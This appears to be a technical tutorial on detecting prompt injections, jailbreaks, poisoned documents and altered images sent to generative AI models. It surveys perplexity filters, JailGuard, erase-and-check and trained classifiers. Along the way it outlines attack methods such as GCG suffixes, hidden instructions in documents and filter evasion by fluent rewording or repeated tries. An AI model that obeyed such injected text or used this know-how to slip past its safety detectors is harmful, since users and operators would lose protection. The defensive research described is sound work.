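# Detecting adversarial manipulation of inputs to generative AI models

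## Adversarial inputs and what a detector must do

A generative AI model produces text, images or sound in response to an input, which might be a question, a document to summarize or a photograph to describe. An adversarial input is one crafted to make the model produce an output that its user or operator does not want, such as a false statement, a leaked password or content the model should refuse to give. The model under attack is the target model. A detector is any procedure that examines an input, sometimes together with the model's response, and either labels the input as manipulated or clean, or gives it a suspicion score.

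Detection matters more now that developers build models into email clients, search engines and agents (models that carry out tasks by operating tools such as a web browser). Strangers have a reason to attack an assistant that reads their mail and can also send files. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published its latest list for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that a model will process, ranked first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

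### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model runs, the application joins its inputs into a single sequence: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any web page, file or email the task requires. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the answer is complete.

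Developers mark the parts of a model's input with special tokens called role tags, which show where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool's output begins. Training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in a web page from affecting the output the way a developer's sentence would.

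Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that current language models cannot be fixed this way, because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. On this view, developers can reduce the risk and limit the damage, but should avoid using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

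The difficulty begins at the model's first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it came from the developer or from an incoming email, so the model has to infer from context whether to treat it as an instruction or as data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, which makes data numerically different from instructions from the first layer on. Averaged over several small open models, this change cut the success rate of injections in the text portion of the BIPIA benchmark from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the out-of-distribution part of another benchmark, StruQ, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%.

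Role tags are a weak signal even inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to read from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text under different tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they were applied to an ordinary conversation about gardening, style affected the scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

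Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Suppose somebody has to guess, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source, and both cases are equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

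where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even a perfect guesser errs 1% of the time. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since trusted and untrusted texts share most of their vocabulary. For the context-dependent representations deeper in the network, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume overlap and do not prove it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee under stated conditions and leaves open how large the error is in practice. It also exempts designs that enforce separation by other means, for example separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or a program outside the model that decides whether a tool may run.

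Many detectors are also language models and read the suspect text as part of the same kind of sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that such detectors can be attacked too, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

### Four kinds of adversarial input

A **jailbreak** is an input from the user that gets the model to produce content it should refuse. For example, a tutoring service might allow its model to give hints but not finished answers. A pupil could still get the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud.

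In a **prompt injection**, an attacker puts an instruction in material that the model processes for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar, real case in academic publishing, where research papers contained hidden prompts demanding a positive review, aimed at referees who have a chatbot read the papers for them.

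A **poisoned document** exploits retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and then answers from them. The document need not contain any instruction. If somebody plants a page saying that a museum opens at noon when it opens at ten, a chatbot that retrieves the page repeats the wrong hour. NIST cites work in which a single crafted document in the collection was enough to serve several different attack goals.

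**Altered images and audio** contain small changes that a person would probably not notice. In the usual example, an attacker adjusts the pixels in a photograph of a panda and the model labels it a gibbon. Faint noise added to a recording might produce a transcript that puts a meeting at nine when the speaker said five. Images suit this attack better than text, which can only be changed by whole tokens. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker with access to the model can calculate which tiny adjustments change the output most.

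The vocabulary is not settled. Correia and colleagues follow NIST in classing jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection. They point out that NIST lists jailbreaking under attacks by the user in one place and under attacks through outside material in another. Two detectors advertised for "prompt injection" may therefore have been tested on quite different inputs.

Models also make mistakes that nobody engineered, such as inventing references, misreading charts and repeating errors from honest but outdated pages. NIST's definitions require deliberate interference, which is hard for a detector to establish because the text does not state intent. The museum page with the wrong hour might have been planted deliberately, or the museum may have changed its hours last month. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that anyone manipulated the input. Conversely, a lecture on computer security may quote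 an injection word for word and be harmless.

For detection, the most useful distinction is between inputs that change which task the model performs and inputs that leave the task unchanged but make the answer wrong. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) formalize this distinction in *DataSentinel*, which uses a specially trained language model to detect injections. An application joins an instruction *s* to some data *x*, and the model should return the correct answer *y*. A prompt injection alters *x* so that the model returns the answer to a different task, chosen by the attacker. A classic adversarial example also alters *x*, but the model still attempts the task in *s* and gets it wrong. For example, a spam filter under such an attack still checks for spam but classifies the attacker's message as legitimate.

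When an attack changes the model's task, a detector can look for an instruction where there should be only data, or for a model that stops doing what its operator asked. Attacks that spoil the answer without changing the task are harder to detect because they leave neither sign. Poisoned documents and altered images usually belong to this second group, although an image can also carry written instructions. Jailbreaks fit this division less well, since the user is entitled to set the task and the dispute is over whether the model should carry it out.

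### Where a detector sits and what a flag sets off

The simplest arrangement is to put the detector in front of the model as a gateway. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the detector checks one input at a time, keeps no state between requests, blocks what it flags and forwards the rest unchanged. A gateway acts before any harm can occur, but it can base its decision only on the input.

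Other detectors work while the model is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, paired a classifier on the input with a second one that read the output as it appeared. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), judges each stretch of output together with the input that led to it, since either can look innocent without the other. A detector can also check the complete response before release. That gives it the most evidence, but the check may come too late if an agent has already acted, for example by sending an email.

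An application can respond to a flag in several ways. The bluntest is to block the request. Shire and Kim point out that when a model itself refuses a harmless request, the user can sometimes rephrase it, whereas a request blocked at the gateway never reaches the model. If the suspect text is one retrieved document among many, the application can drop it and answer from the others, though it loses any true information that document held. The application can also ask a person to confirm the next step, which suits rare, high-stakes actions such as bank transfers, or send the input to a slower and more accurate detector. In one version of Anthropic's system, a first stage that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a second stage that used much more. Because the first stage didn't refuse any requests itself, its false alarms used extra computing time but did not turn users away.

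### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag every input that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. If a detector flags 180 of 200 manipulated inputs and 10 of 1,000 clean ones, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. Some false positives come from over-defense, flagging harmless inputs because they contain words or formats common in attacks.

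AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking inputs from the operator's decision to allow or block an input at one fixed threshold.

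A detector can rank attacks above most clean inputs and still be useless for blocking them. Suppose 1% of clean inputs score higher than every attack, and the other 99% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.99, but an operator who can accept an FPR of only 0.5% will catch no attacks, because the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score.

For this reason, many evaluations report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does so for detectors that screen the output of agents' tools, but cautions that it sets the 1% threshold on the same clean examples it uses for evaluation. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, on data that may not resemble future traffic, so the published figures tend to favor the detectors.

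Another common measure, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It depends heavily on the threshold. In the experiments in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), recall at the default threshold of 0.5 stayed close to 100% nearly everywhere, while the false positive rate varied with document length.

### Why rare attacks demand very few false alarms

In most deployments nearly all inputs are clean, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are manipulated, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are correct.

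*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives the general formula, an application of Bayes' rule in which π is the share of inputs that are manipulated:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

With the TPR held at 90% and 100 attacks per million inputs, the result depends almost entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 29,997 | 0.3% |
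| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The top row is realistic. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, at a setting where it caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless inputs, and concluded that hardly any provider would want to deploy it. The 0.05% row corresponds to the best figure that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's system on real traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. Their figure is the share of all traffic flagged, including real attacks, but when attacks are this rare it is nearly the same as the share of harmless inputs flagged.

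TPR, FPR and AUROC do not change with the proportion of attacks, so none of them shows what share of flags are false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of proportions, since operators rarely know the true one. The precision they need depends on what the system does after a flag. A phone call to confirm a large transfer may be worth making even if most such calls prove unnecessary, but the same share of false alarms would be intolerable in a system that cuts off routine conversations. Running the check only at high-stakes moments also raises precision, because attacks make up a larger share of the inputs checked.

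Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. One test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* has 339 clean tool outputs. A single false alarm among them is a rate of 0.3%, and even zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. Showing that a detector stays below 0.05% takes at least thousands of clean examples.

Escalating inputs to a second detector is one way to reach such low rates. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows how the two stages' rates combine. If an input counts as flagged only when both stages flag it, and the stages err independently, their TPRs multiply and so do their FPRs. A first stage with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, followed by a second with 95% and 0.5%, gives about 90% and 0.05% overall. However, two detectors built on the same family of language model tend to fail on the same inputs, which violates the independence assumption. A second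 stage that merely repeats the first's mistakes adds nothing, so it has to rely on different evidence to be useful.

### Attackers who adapt and attackers who repeat

All these rates depend on the particular collection of attacks used to test the detector. A static attack is fixed in advance. In Shire and Kim's benchmark, for instance, the attacker draws from a set list of strategies, gets no feedback from the detector and does not adapt to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack to get past the specific defense in place. A high TPR on static attacks may not carry over to adaptive ones, because an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that the detector misses.

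How far an attacker can adapt depends on what they know. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who may be able to send queries and see the replies but know little else. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Evaluators often assume a white-box attacker because this shows how the defense performs in the worst case. Liu and colleagues give their attacker the internal parameters of both the target model and the detector, and withhold only a secret key that the defender picks at random, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and hide the key. Even a black-box attacker learns the detector's verdict when a message is visibly blocked.

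Plain repetition works too. If a detector misses each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets past is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a detector misses 1% of attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets past it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is about 50% for 69 attempts and 95% for 300.

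Treating attempts as independent is a simplification here as well. Resending the same text to a detector that always scores it the same way gains nothing, and minor variants of one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is lower than the formula gives. For an attacker who learns from each failure, it is higher. Even when an input gets past the detector, the target model may still ignore the injected instruction. An attacker who needs 100 tries against this detector will also set off roughly 99 flags, and David C advises operators to log enough activity to notice somebody refining an attack. Such logging works when the attempts come from one account, but much less well when they arrive as separate web pages with no visible connection.

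The same formula applies to false alarms. Some detectors cut a long document into short overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If each clean window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and these errors are independent, the detector will flag a harmless document of this length 98% of the time.

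## Statistical tests for unlikely text and unstable answers

Some detectors look for side effects of how attacks are built, so they don't need labelled examples to learn from. Strings optimized by a program tend to be very improbable as text, and many attacks stop working when a few characters change.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

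PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here *t* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the text would have a perplexity of 50.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in response to greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method from 2023. GCG appends about 20 tokens to a request that the model would refuse, then keeps swapping them for tokens that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't favor readable text, so it usually ends in gibberish, which has a high perplexity.

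Perplexity can miss a short improbable string in a long document because it is based on an average over all tokens. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 5.6, which corresponds to an average negative log-probability of 1.72 per token. An attacker adds four tokens of probability 0.001, each with a negative log-probability of 6.91. In an 8-token text, they raise the average to 4.3 and the perplexity to about 75. In a 100-token text, the average is only 1.93 and the perplexity about 6.9, close to that of ordinary text. Filters therefore slide a short window along the text and flag it if any window scores too high. A ten-token window containing all four tokens has a perplexity of about 45, however long the document is. Checking more windows also produces more false alarms.

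In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts made with GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. With so few tokens to average over, one unlikely token dominates the score. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, and that doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045, which is above the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

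They addressed this by training a small classifier on perplexity and length. Length helps because a GCG prompt is a complete request plus a long suffix, so it is never very short. On held-out data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of ordinary prose.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters, one that scored the whole prompt and one that scored ten-token windows. They set each threshold at the highest score found in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only the added suffix could trigger a flag. Both filters stopped nearly every GCG prompt. The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed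 rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered dropping that many requests untenable and suggested passing the flagged ones to other defenses instead.

They also tried an optimizer that had to keep perplexity low while it searched. Between 17% and 32% of its strings passed the windowed filter, depending on their length. The defense did fairly well, but its success depended on 2023 optimizers being bad at producing natural text.

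Attackers can avoid high perplexity by having a language model write the attack, since a fluent instruction is predictable text whatever it asks for. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, reports a test of a perplexity filter on a version of Gemini 2.0 that reads a calendar invitation and may leak the user's passport number. The filter was set to a false-positive rate of 1%, and the attacks were prepared without any knowledge of it. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack methods produced natural language with no notable rise in perplexity, and the team expected the filter to help only against the third, which appends random tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of a whole prompt, so it can locate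 strange stretches of text, which fluent injections don't contain.

Perplexity filters take little compute because they need only one pass of a small model over the input and no generated text. Jain and colleagues computed perplexity with the target model itself, which has to process the prompt anyway.

### Changing the input and comparing the answers

*SmoothLLM* (2023) tests whether an attack still works after random changes to the prompt. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the target model on all of them. A simple check labels each response as jailbroken or not. If the jailbroken share exceeds a set margin, the system returns one of the jailbroken responses; otherwise, it returns one of the others. GCG suffixes tend to fail when their characters change, so the model refuses most of the altered copies and the user gets a refusal. As *Algorithms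 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains, the method alters the entire prompt because the defender does not know whether there is a suffix or where it is.

Random typos are less effective against attacks that work through their meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes work well against GCG but give only moderate protection against fluent jailbreaks, and that they worsen answers to ordinary requests. It proposes changes that preserve meaning, such as rewording.

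SmoothLLM also has to detect bad responses. This is fairly easy for jailbreaks, since a refusal contains phrases like "I'm sorry". It is harder for prompt injections, because a successful one might only produce "not spam", which would be a good answer for some other email.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the answers differ from one another. The journal version of their work appeared in 2025. JailGuard processes an input as follows:

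1. It makes eight altered copies of the input.
2. It runs the target model on each copy and turns each answer into a vector, the average of its word vectors.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of answers. Each answer then has a row of eight similarities, which JailGuard rescales to sum to 1, like a probability distribution.
4. It compares every two rows *Qᵢ* and *Qⱼ* by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)), which is 0 when the rows are identical.
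5. It flags the input if any divergence reaches a threshold, 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. It also flags the input if all eight answers are refusals, since these would resemble each other.

Suppose there are three answers, the first two identical and the third with a similarity of 0.9 to both. Before rescaling, the first row is (1, 1, 0.9) and the third is (0.9, 0.9, 1). Their divergence is about 0.005, and the input passes. If the third answer is instead a refusal with a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the divergence is about 0.19, and this one answer is enough for JailGuard to flag the input. In SmoothLLM, the other copies would outvote it.

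JailGuard has 18 ways of altering an input, called mutators. Eight alter text and ten alter images. Correia and colleagues sort such alterations by whether they change characters, tokens or whole sentences. JailGuard's text mutators cover a similar range, from inserting punctuation to translating the text into another language and back. Two of them focus on the sentences with the most frequently repeated words, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat the name and rules of an invented character. The image mutators include rotation and blurring.

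Inserting scattered punctuation hardly disturbs a long role-play script, but replacing words with synonyms disturbs almost any prompt. Synonym replacement exposed 97% of the attacks from one automated jailbreak method, but let only 72% of harmless prompts through. The default setting for text chooses at random among punctuation, translation and one of the two mutators that target repeated material.

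The test set had 11,000 items and 15 types of attack, 12 on text and 3 on images. With the default settings, JailGuard labelled 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the image inputs correctly. On images, it caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless inputs. These figures probably overstate its performance somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose the mutators and thresholds using 70% of the data and then reported results on all of it. They warn that performance may drop on unseen attacks and advise users to tune the settings for their own model.

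Zhang and colleagues attribute most of JailGuard's errors to mixing mutators. A harmless request may get similar answers when one mutator makes all the copies, but very different ones when several do. Without the errors due to mixing, accuracy on text would be about 96%. Other false alarms come from requests with many good answers. A model asked to suggest names for a chat group gives a different list every time, even without mutation. A factual question can also cause a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, most answers agreed, but a few worded the same fact so differently that the divergence reached 0.11. Making more copies increases this risk, since 8 answers form 28 pairs and 32 answers form 496. In a smaller experiment, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the share of text attacks caught from 66% to 100%, while overall accuracy peaked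 between 6 and 14 copies and then fell. JailGuard also misses some attacks because the model may answer every altered copy of a mildly harmful request in the same helpful way.

Each check requires eight extra calls to the target model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these calls use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices, and take one to two seconds if run in parallel.

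### Erase-and-check

Neither perplexity filters nor JailGuard is guaranteed to catch an attack that nobody has tried yet. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) provide such a guarantee for one narrow class of jailbreak in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter, which can be any procedure that labels a prompt harmful or safe. They tried two models as the filter: the language model Llama 2, given suitable instructions, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task.

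In the simplest version, the attacker can only add tokens to the end of the prompt. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen maximum *d*. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request *P* and appends a string *α* of at most *d* tokens. One of the erasures removes exactly *α* and leaves *P*. If the filter flags *P* by itself, erase-and-check has to flag *P* + *α*, whatever *α* contains and however the attacker found it. For a collection of harmful requests, and for a filter whose verdict may vary from run to run, the guarantee is

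E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens,

where both outputs are 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over the collection. In words, the detection rate under attack is at least as high as the filter's rate on the same requests with nothing added. Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify their system without making a single attack. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the plain AdvBench requests and DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set, so 92% and 100% are the certified rates. Fluent additions get no advantage here, unlike with a perplexity filter.

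The guarantee depends on flagging a prompt when even one erased version looks harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the versions could not certify any addition longer than *d*/2, because the added tokens create new versions that may all look safe and outnumber the rest.

Guarding against an attacker with more freedom takes many more checks. The table counts them for a 100-token prompt, including the check of the full prompt.

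| Where the added tokens may be | Growth with prompt length *n* and limit *d* | Checks for *d* = 3 | Checks for *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about n × d | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about nᵈ for small d | 166,751 | more than 10²⁰ |

With the small DistilBERT filter, checking a prompt for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds at *d* = 2 and 28 seconds at *d* = 6. Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, so this check would be far too slow for an email or a web page.

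Each additional check can also flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. These prompts were easy cases, mostly encyclopedia-style questions written by ChatGPT. A harder case would be "How do I kill a Python process?", which might look harmful once its last words are erased. To address this, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on truncated safe prompts and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request is too short or incomplete.

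The proof applies only if removing the added tokens leaves the original request word for word. If the attacker rewords the request, translates it or spreads it through a story, erasing tokens cannot restore a sentence that the filter is known to flag. The guarantee also does not cover additions longer than *d* tokens, or the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed in the first place. It does not cover a prompt injection such as "approve this candidate" either, because that contains nothing a filter for harmful requests would recognize.

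Operators who don't need the proof can skip most of the checks. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions caught over 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Without any erasing, the DistilBERT filter missed all of these prompts when the suffixes were 20 tokens long.

### How the tests compare

Zhang and colleagues ran perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM on the same 10,000 text inputs as JailGuard, with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the target model. The false-positive rates for the last two rows follow from their published precision and recall.

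| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Accuracy | Extra calls to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ten-token windows | 99.4% | 94.2% | 43.2% | none |
| SmoothLLM, best variant | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.3% | up to 8 |
| JailGuard, default settings | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.1% | 8 |

The perplexity filter ranks last because it flagged nearly every input. Flagging every input would have scored 40%, since 40% of them were attacks. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using Jain and colleagues' method, which had produced false alarms on about 9% of ordinary prompts in the earlier study. A perplexity threshold evidently has to be rechecked when it is used with a different model and set of prompts.

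SmoothLLM's detection rate is low partly because half the attacks in the test set were injections, which it was never designed to recognize. When Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's mutators but replaced its divergence test with SmoothLLM's vote on refusal phrases, the share of attacks caught fell from 86% to 42%. When they combined SmoothLLM's character changes with the divergence test, the share stayed between 83% and 87%, though with more false alarms. So most of JailGuard's advantage in catching attacks comes from comparing the answers with one another.

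Google's experiments cast some doubt on the assumption that attacks are fragile. One defense tested on Gemini had another model paraphrase the retrieved text before Gemini read it, in the hope that small changes of wording would break the injection, but it was only marginally successful. The attackers had optimized each injection to work across many different conversations, which may also have made it less sensitive to wording. An injection that survives paraphrasing would tend to produce the same bad answer for all eight of JailGuard's copies, leaving no divergence to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew how JailGuard picks out repeated sentences, and detection fell by at most six percentage points, but those attackers did not try to make their attacks more stable.

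Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) judge in *PVDetector* that training-free detectors which look only at inputs and outputs have limited effectiveness, and they read the model's internal activations instead. False alarms are the more immediate obstacle to using JailGuard on all traffic. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, JailGuard would catch 86 of them and flag about 138,000 harmless inputs, based on its detection and false-alarm rates for text. It would also need eight million extra model calls.

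## Classifiers trained to label inputs

JailGuard needs eight extra answers from the target model for every input it checks, while a trained classifier needs one pass through a much smaller network. The classifier needs less computation per input because its developers have already trained it to distinguish attacks from harmless inputs, using examples of both. The inputs it flags depend heavily on those examples.

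### From labelled text to a score

Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are two free examples of such classifiers. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 for its Llama 4 models in 2025, and in its documentation (*Llama Prompt Guard 2*) it tells developers to switch from the first version. University researchers introduced PIGuard under the name InjecGuard (Li and Liu, 2024, *InjecGuard*) and later renamed it (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *PIGuard*). Both classifiers build on DeBERTa, a family of small language models from Microsoft that turn text into numbers but do not generate text.

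The first step is to gather labelled data. Li and Liu merged 20 public datasets into a training set of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections. The public data contained few attacks hidden in formats such as CSV files, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 435 more injections across 17 formats, including emails and log files. Meta gives only an outline of its data, which combines public collections of web text, user prompts and known attacks with synthetic injections and material from attempts to defeat earlier versions of its classifier.

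Whoever trains a classifier also has to decide what counts as an attack. The first Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had one label for jailbreaks and another for outside material containing instructions. Meta dropped the second label because it proved too broad to be useful. According to the model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the new version labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Under that definition, a line in a job application that only asks the model to approve the candidate might count as benign.

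Next, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and puts a marker at the start. The encoder, the main part of the network, gives each token a vector and updates it layer by layer using the other tokens. After the last layer, the vector at the start marker summarizes the whole text. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters in the encoder's layers. On a data-center GPU, the larger one takes 92 milliseconds to process a full input and the smaller one takes 19. Only the larger one builds on a multilingual model.

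The tokenizer can be a weak point, because inserted spaces or look-alike letters break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. *Comparative Benchmarking of Deep Learning Architectures for Detecting Adversarial Attacks* (Kushnerov, Shevchuk and colleagues, 2026) compares eight small networks trained on 39,234 labelled prompts. The word-level transformer had a robustness score of 0.61 against inserted spaces, while a recurrent network that read single characters scored 1.0. On unaltered text, the character-level network was 96.0% accurate, compared with 96.8% for the best word-level network. Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer to resist this kind of alteration.

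The output layer turns the summary vector into two numbers, a score for "benign" and a score for "malicious". A standard formula converts them into a value between 0 and 1:

p = exp(z_mal) / (exp(z_ben) + exp(z_mal))

If the benign score is 1 and the malicious score is 4, *p* is about 0.95.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log *p* for an attack and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless text, where *p* is the network's estimated probability that the text is an attack. With *p* at 0.95, the loss is 0.05 if the text is an attack and 3.0 if it is harmless, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a confident correct answer. After each batch of examples, the training program shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. PIGuard's training made three passes through the data in batches of 32.

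Meta adds a second term to the loss for Prompt Guard 2 that penalizes strongly negative energy on harmless prompts, which discourages the network from fitting the harmless training examples too closely. Energy is usually defined as −log(exp(z_ben) + exp(z_mal)), where z_ben and z_mal are the benign and malicious scores. The value *p* depends only on the difference between the two scores, while energy also depends on how high they are. For example, benign and malicious scores of 8 and 1 give the same *p* as 2 and −5, about 0.001, but the energy is about −8 for the first pair and −2 for the second.

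On Meta's private benchmark of English jailbreaks, AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998 between the two versions, but the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta credits the new loss, but it also enlarged the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

The last step is to choose a threshold. By default the software picks the label with the higher score, which is the same as a threshold of 0.5. *PIGuard onnx*, a version of PIGuard repackaged for other software, recommends 0.9 because the default blocks too much harmless text.

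A classifier's score overstates the chance that an input is an attack if attacks are rarer in real traffic than in its training data. Attacks make up a fifth of PIGuard's training data but may be one in 10,000 inputs in real traffic. If the scores are accurate for the training mix and only the proportion of attacks changes, the chance can be corrected with Bayes' rule. A score of 0.9 represents odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these by the odds of an attack in real traffic (1 to 9,999) and dividing by the odds in the training data (15,666 to 61,089) gives a chance of about 0.35%.

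Both classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 English words. Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 2,000-word document fills about six segments, and each can trigger a false alarm. Truncating the text instead can remove the attack. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version that an outside developer retrained for retrieved text, has to drop the beginning of a long document rather than the end, because some of the attacks it targets appear at the end.

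### Over-defense and trigger words

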